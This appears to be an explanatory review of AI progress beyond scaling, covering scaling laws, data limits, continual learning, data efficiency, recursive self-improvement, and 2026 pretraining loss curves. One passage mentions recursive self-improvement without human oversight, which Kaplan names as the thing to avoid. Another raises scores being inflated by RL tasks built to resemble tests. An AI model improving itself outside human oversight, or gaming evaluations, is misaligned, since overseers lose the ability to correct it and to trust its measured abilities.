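# Research Directions Beyond Scaling in AI: Continual Learning, Data Efficiency and Self-Improvement

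## What scaling is, and what else could drive progress

Scaling means improving an AI model by training it with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more data, and more compute (the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, owe much of their progress to scaling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called the first half of the decade an age of scaling.

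Besides scaling, AI could progress through models that keep learning after training, learn as much from far fewer examples, or help build their successors. Researchers disagree about how much each of these could speed up progress, and about whether progress would slow without them. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what scaling does and where it might stop.

### How training works

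A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token. Its parameters start out random. At each position in a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A formula compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that makes the true text more likely. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the hope that the regularities a model absorbs will help it predict text it has never seen. A model that predicts the next line of a computer program well has learned something about programming. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), goes further and treats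 most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from checking the final answer in mathematics, or from running the code in programming. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant, among other things. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, instead describes later training, including RL, as giving the model access to knowledge it gained in pretraining.

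The later stage can matter a great deal. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining results but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. "Scaling" can therefore mean increasing pretraining, RL, or the amount of computation a finished model uses for each answer. Most of the established theory covers only pretraining.

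### Loss, the quantity that scaling lowers

Researchers measure pretraining by its loss, the average error in predicting the next token of text that they held back from training. Raschka illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.10. After "I really" it gives "like" 0.25, and after "I really like" it gives "chocolate" 0.02. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

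- "really": −ln 0.10 = 2.30
- "like": −ln 0.25 = 1.39
- "chocolate": −ln 0.02 = 3.91

The average, 2.53, is the model's loss on the sentence. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 instead, its loss would have been 2.30. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Some authors report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it falls from 12.6 to 10, and a perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. The loss is also called "log-perplexity" or "cross-entropy".

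Loss figures from different companies are not directly comparable, because the score depends on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the chocolate sentence, if a tokenizer split "chocolate" into two pieces, the second piece would be nearly certain once the first had appeared. The same total error would then be spread over four predictions instead of three, and the loss would drop from 2.53 to about 1.90 with no improvement in the model.

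### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss followed a power law in each of the three. When compute was allocated optimally, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so 100 times the compute multiplies loss by about 0.79. Halving the loss on the same curve would take about a million (2^20) times the compute.

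Returns like that are better than they look, because a small fall in loss can bring large gains in ability. According to Pachocki's figures, on OpenAI's current test set GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The loss fell by less than a quarter from the first of these models to the last, though RL and other methods also improved over the same years. A scaling law forecasts the loss, but not which abilities will appear at a given loss.

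A pure power law also cannot hold for ever, because it would carry loss down to zero, and text is never perfectly predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a form that has a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because language is partly unpredictable. No model can predict with certainty whether the speaker will name chocolate or music. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for learning from a finite amount of text. The constants A and B set the size of each penalty, and the exponents a and b set how fast it shrinks as N or D grows. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated all five constants from the results of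 more than 400 training runs. Their estimate of a is about 0.34, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the first penalty by a little over half and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

The formula is useful for deciding how to split a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out the adjustments. With fixed compute, a larger model therefore has to be trained on less text. The value of N that minimises L grows as compute to the power b/(a+b), and the best D grows as compute to the power a/(a+b). If a and b are about equal, both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute should be used to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens.

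This overturned the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended using ten times the compute for 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the difference to the earlier team's use of the same learning-rate schedule, the plan for shrinking the adjustments to a model during training, for both long and short runs. They tested their own rule against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb.

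The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter has held up better than the constants behind it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published constants were badly fitted, but the corrected fit agreed with the original team's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the practical advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers have moved away from the rule because a small model trained on far more text is cheaper to serve to millions of users, and some now train on about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

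### Where scale could meet limits

Text appears to be the scarcest ingredient. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples. Over five years, that is 16% more text and about a thousand times more compute. The square-root rule makes the mismatch smaller, but the best amount of text to train on still doubles every year, much faster than the supply grows.

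*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate of the usable stock of public human-written text, about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The team multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the average amount of text on a page to get a raw stock of around 510 trillion tokens. They kept only the 10% to 40% good enough for training, then scaled the result up because models can usefully train on the same text several times. The largest known training sets in 2024 held around 15 trillion tokens. If they doubled every year, they would grow by a factor of 20, to the size of the usable stock, in a little over four years. That is consistent with the team's median date of 2028 for using up the stock, which has an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Heavy use of small models trained on a lot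 of text for their size would bring the date forward.

Running out of data would not halt progress at once. With D fixed in the formula, the last term stays constant, but increasing N can still lower the loss towards E + B/D^b. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, before gains levelled off, this could improve models as much as up to a hundredfold increase in compute would under ordinary scaling. Private messages and closed social platforms might hold a further two quadrillion tokens or so, but they estimated that using these would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously harm privacy. They considered text written by models more promising, especially in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. They expected some mixture of such methods to succeed.

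Growth in training compute also has limits. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a length developers would reach around 2027. Longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Chip supply is another constraint, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by 2.5 times a year, half the pace of frontier training compute. Leading companies can expand their compute faster than the total only while their share of it is rising, and Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years.

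Published results do not yet show a slowdown from these limits. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The argument from limits may still be right about the end of the decade, but it was a poor basis for predicting 2026.

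### Other ways to faster progress

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from new experience after training, without losing old abilities. Most current models do not do this. Their parameters stay fixed after release, and what a user tells them lasts only while it remains in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Further training on new material is the obvious remedy, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities. Continual learning would change the pace of progress mainly by adding abilities. Much of what an experienced employee knows about a particular firm or machine is not written down, so pretraining on public text cannot supply it. Villalobos and colleagues thought that learning from users, sensors or real experiments would probably be necessary for models to surpass human knowledge of the real world.

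Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example, and for pretraining text it is usually called data efficiency. People learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs, which suggests that large gains are possible. Kim and colleagues estimate that, by changing the training recipe, they matched the result of a standard recipe with 5.17 times less text. Applied to all available text, a gain of that size would be equivalent to having about five times as much. If demand for text doubled every year, this would postpone a shortage by about 2.4 years. However, their method uses more compute to reduce the text needed, so data efficiency is distinct from compute efficiency, which is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency has also improved, and Villalobos and colleagues cite one estimate that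 the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, with a wide interval of 1.3 to 6.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Unlike continual learning and data efficiency, which each add a particular ability to a model, it speeds up research as a whole, including work on those two directions. If methods improve by a factor of 2.5 a year and AI doubled the speed of research, they would improve by a factor of about 6 a year. This assumes that ideas and labour set the pace. If researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish on scarce chips, faster thinking would help much less. Kaplan singles out recursive self-improvement without human oversight as the thing to avoid because of the stakes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity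 as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for RL and similar training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the loop could start even if pretraining stopped improving now.

### Kinds of evidence

Arguments from experienced researchers are the most common evidence on all three directions. With a good argument, a researcher can identify an ability that models lack and explain why more of the same training would not supply it, but cannot measure how much the gap matters. A gap that looks fundamental may also close through ordinary engineering.

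Loss curves and benchmark scores from frontier models record progress at full scale, but its causes are hard to separate because developers change many things at once. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the time the first reasoning models appeared, but heavier RL, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI's loss curve has the same problem. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute instead of time, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. Comparing models that match on one factor partly addresses the problem. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight models with equal pretraining loss and estimated that their capability scores still rose about half as fast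 as those of the best open models overall, though he was unsure whether this holds for closed models.

A controlled experiment can show cause because it changes only one factor, but such experiments tend to be small. Kim and colleagues obtained their factor of 5.17 with 200 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of a frontier training set, and relied on fitted curves to argue that the gain would persist at larger scale. Such curves need caution. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in set-up and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions.

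Observing products and companies can show whether a technique works in daily use and how much of a laboratory's research AI already does. But the companies decide what to measure and publish, and as Kaplan concedes, they rarely release data such as loss curves. Without access to a laboratory, researchers can still use a mathematical model to work out the conditions under which a self-improvement loop speeds up or dies away. Which of these happens in practice depends on quantities that someone still has to measure, such as how much research slows when compute is short.

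## What researchers argued in 2025, and the replies

Sutskever argued for new research in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, and later GPT-3. In 2024 he left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which does research without selling products.

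In his account, researchers spent 2012 to 2020 trying out ideas. From 2020 to 2025 companies scaled up a single recipe, pretraining, which was a low-risk investment because they could be confident that more data and compute would produce a better model. He thought that period was ending, partly because the text would run out. He expected the next one to be a period of research again, "just with big computers". He said another 100-fold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything.

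If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a 100-fold increase will take a little under three years, so Sutskever's claim may soon be tested. He offered no calculation, and the scaling laws do not settle the matter. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a 100-fold increase would lower loss by about as much as the loss of OpenAI's models fell between GPT-3.5 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The comparison is loose, because the two losses are for different text and RL also improved, but a fall of about that size has already accompanied a very large change in ability.

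Sutskever's deeper reason was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning that they do less well in situations unlike those met in training. He described a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. Yet the same models score very well on hard tests. He suspected that companies were inadvertently designing RL tasks to resemble the tests, which would raise scores faster than general ability.

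Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorising every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel guessed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers gather every past problem and then generate more for training. The comparison helps explain how a model could win programming contests and still do poorly at a job. When Patel asked what the second student has, Sutskever called it the "it" factor, which the comparison does not explain.

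One possible explanation is that people start with knowledge inherited through evolution. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours can already see extremely well. But people also learn programming well, and our ancestors had no use for it, so he inferred that people have a better general method of learning than AI models do. That inference is incomplete, because programming may rely on inherited abilities for language and planning. He also allowed that neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which would make it harder for AI to match people.

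Patel asked how anyone might build such a learner. Sutskever replied that he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. He forecast that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. This is the weakest part of his case. Human beings prove that efficient learning is possible, but not that AI needs a new principle to achieve it or that anyone is close to finding one. Outsiders also can't check his forecast, because he gave no method or intermediate steps to support it.

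### Three claims about scaling

People who say the age of scaling is over may mean that each increase in scale now brings less improvement, that scale alone will never produce certain abilities, or that ideas are now scarcer than compute. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that returns are shrinking has held up worst. In April 2025, Silver and Sutton wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that progress from human data alone was "demonstrably slowing", but they gave no measurement. The loss of OpenAI's models has since fallen faster than before, though better methods may account for much of that. Sutskever had told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". Within days he wrote on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would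 still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) described this as walking back his comments.

Sutskever said that scaling had left the field with more companies than ideas "by quite a bit". He argued that important ideas had been tested with little hardware. AlexNet needed only two graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. The original experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used at most 64 GPUs from 2017, which he said were equivalent to about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after researchers had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A small experiment can produce a good idea, but picking that idea out from fifty others may take a great deal of compute.

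Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, interpreted the history differently in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy*. He had recreated a 1989 neural network for recognising handwritten digits. Updating it with 33 years of better algorithms halved its error, but reducing the error further took ten times as much data and much longer training. He was surprised to find that algorithms, data, hardware and software had all mattered about equally, and he expected that to continue.

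SSI's course fits Karpathy's account. In 2025 Sutskever thought the company had enough compute to prove its ideas. In July 2026 it made a deal with the chip maker Nvidia for about ten times as much compute, and Sutskever explained that SSI now had research "worthy of scaling up", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Ideas may have been the bottleneck at first, but SSI needed more compute once it had ideas it believed in. When it made the deal, SSI had released no notable model or paper, so outsiders could not judge those ideas.

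The claim that some abilities are missing could be true even if loss keeps falling. A model could get better at predicting text and solving problems while still forgetting everything its user taught it the day before. To test the claim, someone has to name the missing ability and say what would count as having it, and Sutskever's "something important" is too vague for that.

### Continual learning as the missing ability

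Patel (2025) had been more specific in an essay that June. He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. He was more troubled that the models never got better at the job. His human editors improved by noticing small things and thinking about what audiences liked, and he considered this ability to improve more valuable than raw intelligence.

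Patel asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt. After each failure, the teacher writes better instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No instructions would be good enough, yet users have almost no other way to teach a model. Patel found that a model could pick up his taste partway through a session, after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost this when the session ended. Saving a summary helped only a little. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

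Karpathy agreed that models lacked continual learning, and his conversation with Patel suggests why a session feels so different from training. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each token of training text. It holds about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in the context window, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, not understanding, but they fit Karpathy's description of the parameters as a hazy recollection and the context window as working memory. He said that people seem to move some of each day's experience from working memory to long-term memory during sleep, and that language models have no equivalent. He imagined a model that would review what had happened, generate practice material from it and train a small set of parameters belonging to one user.

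Some researchers inside the companies thought existing methods would be enough for most office work. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told Patel that even if AI progress "totally stalls", companies could easily collect data on white-collar tasks, and he expected those tasks to be automated within five years. Patel thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear under those conditions. They disagreed about whether a job is a collection of tasks that a developer can identify and train for in advance. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner said that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agreed, but argued that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that nobody will build a new training pipeline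 for every small judgement in every workplace.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that people and models differed in degree. He argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what RL does. Models were less reliable at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but they were improving at both. He thought that simple further training with a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product. He added that other weaknesses limited models on most useful tasks. On software projects, they did worse than a person with three hours to spend because they were weak agents or got confused.

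Later progress in software supports that last point. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Wiblin (2026) noted that models could by then complete programming tasks that take a professional a full day. Most models still did not learn from use, so the lack of continual learning was evidently not the main obstacle there. However, programming suits a model without lasting memory unusually well, because much of the information it needs is in the code. Wiblin also found the evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first looked, and pointed out that models still struggled with complex, real-world tasks.

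In a separate argument based on compute, Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation. He expected training runs to reach 10^27 FLOP soon, equal to more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much as a person from each example, using the same amount of compute as a brain, developers would already have enough compute to make it vastly superhuman. So human-level learning would either bring a sudden jump in capability or need much more compute per example than the brain uses. He expected AI to take over AI research before it matched the best human learners.

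A co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, also expected research to be automated first. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. The co-author gave the same odds for the end of 2028, arguing that superhuman programmers would speed up the search for better algorithms. Continual learning might begin crudely, with developers retraining a model on workplace data weekly and later daily. Patel replied in December that he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher lacking a child's basic learning ability would solve a problem that had defeated people for decades. His reply relies on an intuition about what research requires, and a system could be poor at learning a new trade but still good at running thousands of experiments on learning algorithms.

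Patel also pointed out that companies were paying for RL tasks that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which he argued would be pointless if they expected models to learn such skills on the job soon. But a company that expects a breakthrough in three years still has products to sell in the meantime, and teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel granted that teaching a skill once makes sense for common tools, but maintained that most jobs depend too heavily on knowledge particular to one firm for this approach to work.

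He took the low revenue of AI companies as further evidence. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he reasoned that employers would be spending trillions on AI if it could replace them. He rejected the usual explanation that firms are slow to adopt new technology, because they hire new people all the time. Revenue growth since then has weakened this argument. Wiblin reported that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%. That rate cannot last, since it would bring the company's revenue to the size of the world economy in 2028. But such growth shows that models without continual learning can be worth far more than they were earning in 2025, though it does not show whether they could do whole jobs.

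### Experience as a source of data

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, were more concerned with where training data comes from. They argued that imitating people can make a model competent at what people already do, but that existing text does not contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered. A strong learner would also soon outgrow text generated by a fixed procedure. In their view, learning from experience avoids this problem because an agent that improves can attempt harder things and learn from the results.

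Their main example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more through trial and error, using a program that checks each step. This shows that experience can supply far more data than people have written, at least where a computer can recognise success.

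Most work has no such checker. Silver and Sutton proposed grounded rewards, which are scores based on the results of an action. A cake recipe, for example, would be scored by people who ate the cake, rather than by an expert who read the recipe and predicted that it would be good. For a broad goal such as getting fitter, a neural network could combine the user's heart rate, sleep and step count into a single score, and the user's satisfaction would help correct the formula over time. This would allow learning in many fields where nobody can prove an answer right. Learning would also be slower, because some results take a long time to arrive. A drug trial takes years however clever the agent is. Silver and Sutton suggested that such delays might naturally limit the speed of self-improvement.

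Like Patel, they wanted agents to learn over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. But they defined RL broadly enough to include an agent that adapts within its context window, so their proposal does not require changing a model's parameters after release.

Karpathy doubted that an agent could learn mainly from experience without a great deal of prior knowledge. He pointed out that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, which it cannot have learned by trial and error. Evolution gave it most of what it needs, and he saw pretraining on human text as a crude substitute for evolution. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on an agent that tried to operate web pages by keyboard and mouse without such pretraining. It failed because random clicking so rarely earned a reward that the agent had almost nothing to learn from. Newer agents of this kind start from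 a language model and do much better. AlphaProof also started with human proofs, so even Silver and Sutton's best example supports adding experience to human data rather than replacing it. Karpathy was also unimpressed by existing RL methods, because a long attempt yields only a single score at the end.

### What the speakers knew, and what they have revised

Sutskever had left OpenAI more than a year before his interview, and some of his knowledge of current training was second-hand. He cited what people were saying on Twitter when he claimed that companies were now using more compute for RL than for pretraining. His company, SSI, had raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach, which gave him a financial reason to think the usual one inadequate, though he may well have founded SSI because he already thought so. Bricken could see unreleased work at Anthropic, which benefits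 when customers expect rapid automation. Silver and Sutton have devoted their careers to RL. Patel said he was not an AI researcher, and his evidence came mostly from a few writing and editing tasks.

These researchers are better placed to say what models fail at than to predict when the failures will end. Karpathy expected agents to take about a decade to become as useful as an employee or intern, and said he based this on intuition from some 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail. Forecasts have not converged as evidence has accumulated. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion from November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence the following year, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

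Patel's views changed little during 2025. In December he still thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, and he predicted that companies would release early versions in 2026. He expected it to improve gradually, as models' ability to learn from examples in the context window has. That ability was already impressive in GPT-3 and has kept getting better.

Karpathy made the clearest reversal. In October 2025 he said that agents "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee. They had helped him little in writing nanochat, a small and unusual program for building a chatbot from scratch, because they kept pushing his code back towards standard solutions. His timelines were long partly because agents were weak at code "that has never been written before", and AI research consists largely of such code. In November he was still writing about 80% of his code by hand.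 By December agents were writing 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), and he called this the biggest change to his programming in roughly two decades. The reversal concerned coding agents, not continual learning. He warned that the agents still made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking.

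## The record of frontier models from 2022 to 2026

When Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that progress from human data was slowing, outsiders had little way to check. The leading companies kept their pretraining losses secret, and benchmark scores mix the effects of pretraining with those of RL. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models (models at the end of pretraining), and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. These figures, together with a public index of capabilities, allow a partial test of the 2025 claims.

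### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

OpenAI gave figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Private code makes a good test because a model cannot have memorised it from the web. OpenAI's staff already relied on this measure when they built GPT-4.5. In *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among them, one staff member calls the internal codebase their best held-out text and repeats a joke that a model "is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

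Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and then hardly changed. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of figures that Anthropic discussed, reports a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o, released fourteen months after GPT-4. GPT-4.5, a larger model, reached 0.876 in February 2025, but Mowshowitz sees little difference overall between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Loss began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and has since dropped below 0.8.

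Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted this path with two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's newest, unreleased model. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, which is 7.1 times as steep. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Going from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of that range, would take about three years at the earlier pace and a little over five months at the later one.

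The exact ratio is uncertain. METR has since said that loss fell four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The first line also averages a quick improvement with a long plateau, since the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about as large as the total drop the line implies for 2022 to 2025.

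Anyone who said in early 2025 that pretraining had slowed was therefore right about OpenAI's models at the time.

### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

On Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 curve, fivefold annual growth in compute multiplies loss by about 0.92 each year. If a series of models starts with a loss of 1.00, its loss falls by 0.077 in the first year, 0.071 in the second and 0.066 in the third. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes a floor below which loss cannot fall, which makes the gains shrink faster. With steady growth in compute, a chart of loss against time should gradually flatten.

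OpenAI's curve did the opposite, and compute alone could hardly have caused it. On a power-law curve, the rate of decline is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth in compute. If fivefold yearly growth had produced the slow trend, a trend seven times steeper would have required compute to grow about 78,000-fold (5^7) a year.

That calculation assumes the slow trend was normal, which is doubtful. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by about 6% a year, close to the 8% a year on the 2020 curve, though that curve was for different text. OpenAI's progress over the full four years looks fairly ordinary, and the plateau from 2023 to 2025 needs explaining as much as the fall that ended it.

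### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than those before it. It also scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear. One likely reason, Techkoll reports, is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. So the lull before 2026 was at least partly specific to OpenAI and does not show that pretraining had stopped working.

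The two curves cannot show which company has the better base models, because each company tests on its own code and the tokenizers may differ. oaoage reports that only the slopes can be compared. Comparing slopes can also mislead, because a tokenizer that splits code into fewer tokens makes both the loss and any change in it look larger.

### Possible causes of the faster fall

OpenAI may have begun training larger models after a delay. Mowshowitz concludes that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was bigger. He notes that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. The first part of the 2026 fall in loss was therefore only a return to the level GPT-4.5 had reached fourteen months earlier.

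GPT-4.5 also gives a rough idea of how much larger training runs lower loss. An OpenAI staff member explains in *GPT 4.5* that each whole number in the GPT series stood for about 100 times more compute. Half a step would therefore be about ten times more. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 lowered loss by 0.034. If OpenAI's training compute then grew fivefold a year, it rose about 17-fold by November 2026. With the same reduction in loss for each tenfold increase in compute, that would lower loss by a further 0.04. Loss actually fell from 0.876 to 0.76, so on this estimate larger runs explain a little over a third of the fall.

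Anthropic's experience also suggests that size was not the main cause. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. Greenblatt had expected training runs to reach 10^27 FLOP soon. However, McCandlish was describing released models, and Anthropic's loss fell most sharply with a model it has not released.

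The rest would have to come from better methods. Researchers may have found improvements in data, model design and training over several years while their company concentrated on reasoning, and then applied them all in a new base model. Raschka expects some gains in pretraining to come from fairly boring work of this kind, such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. If a backlog of human research caused the fall in loss, loss should go back to falling more slowly once the backlog runs out.

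AI systems may also have sped up the research, in which case the fast trend could last or even steepen. But they probably didn't cause the start of the fall. GPT-5.3 came out in February 2026, and a base model takes months to design and train, so most of the work on it must have happened in 2025. Karpathy was still writing most of his code by hand in November of that year. OpenAI's staff could use new models before the public could, but AI help is still more likely to have contributed to the later part of the fall than to its start. Pachocki suggested that AI could bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, which also implies that the largest effects are still to come.

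The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that some of the acceleration is a measurement artifact. He objected that OpenAI tested its models on code and that newer models train with more focus on code, so they might improve more on this test than at prediction in general. Ivanov checked a version of this objection with 19 open-weight models, using text written after their training data ended. Losses on code, web text and a third mixture of material were strongly correlated, and his results hardly changed with the choice of text. This weakens Ord's objection, though OpenAI may have changed its mix of training text more than the developers of these models did.

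OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, which makes each figure less certain. But every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy sample would have been easy for all of them. Chance could distort the gap between two similar models, but it is much less likely to have produced a fall of more than 0.1 across several releases.

A change of tokenizer could matter more. OpenAI switched from the cl100k tokenizer to o200k with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. If o200k splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens, for example, the loss per token would be about 5% higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to about 0.86 in GPT-4's units, and the chart would fail to show a real improvement in 2024.

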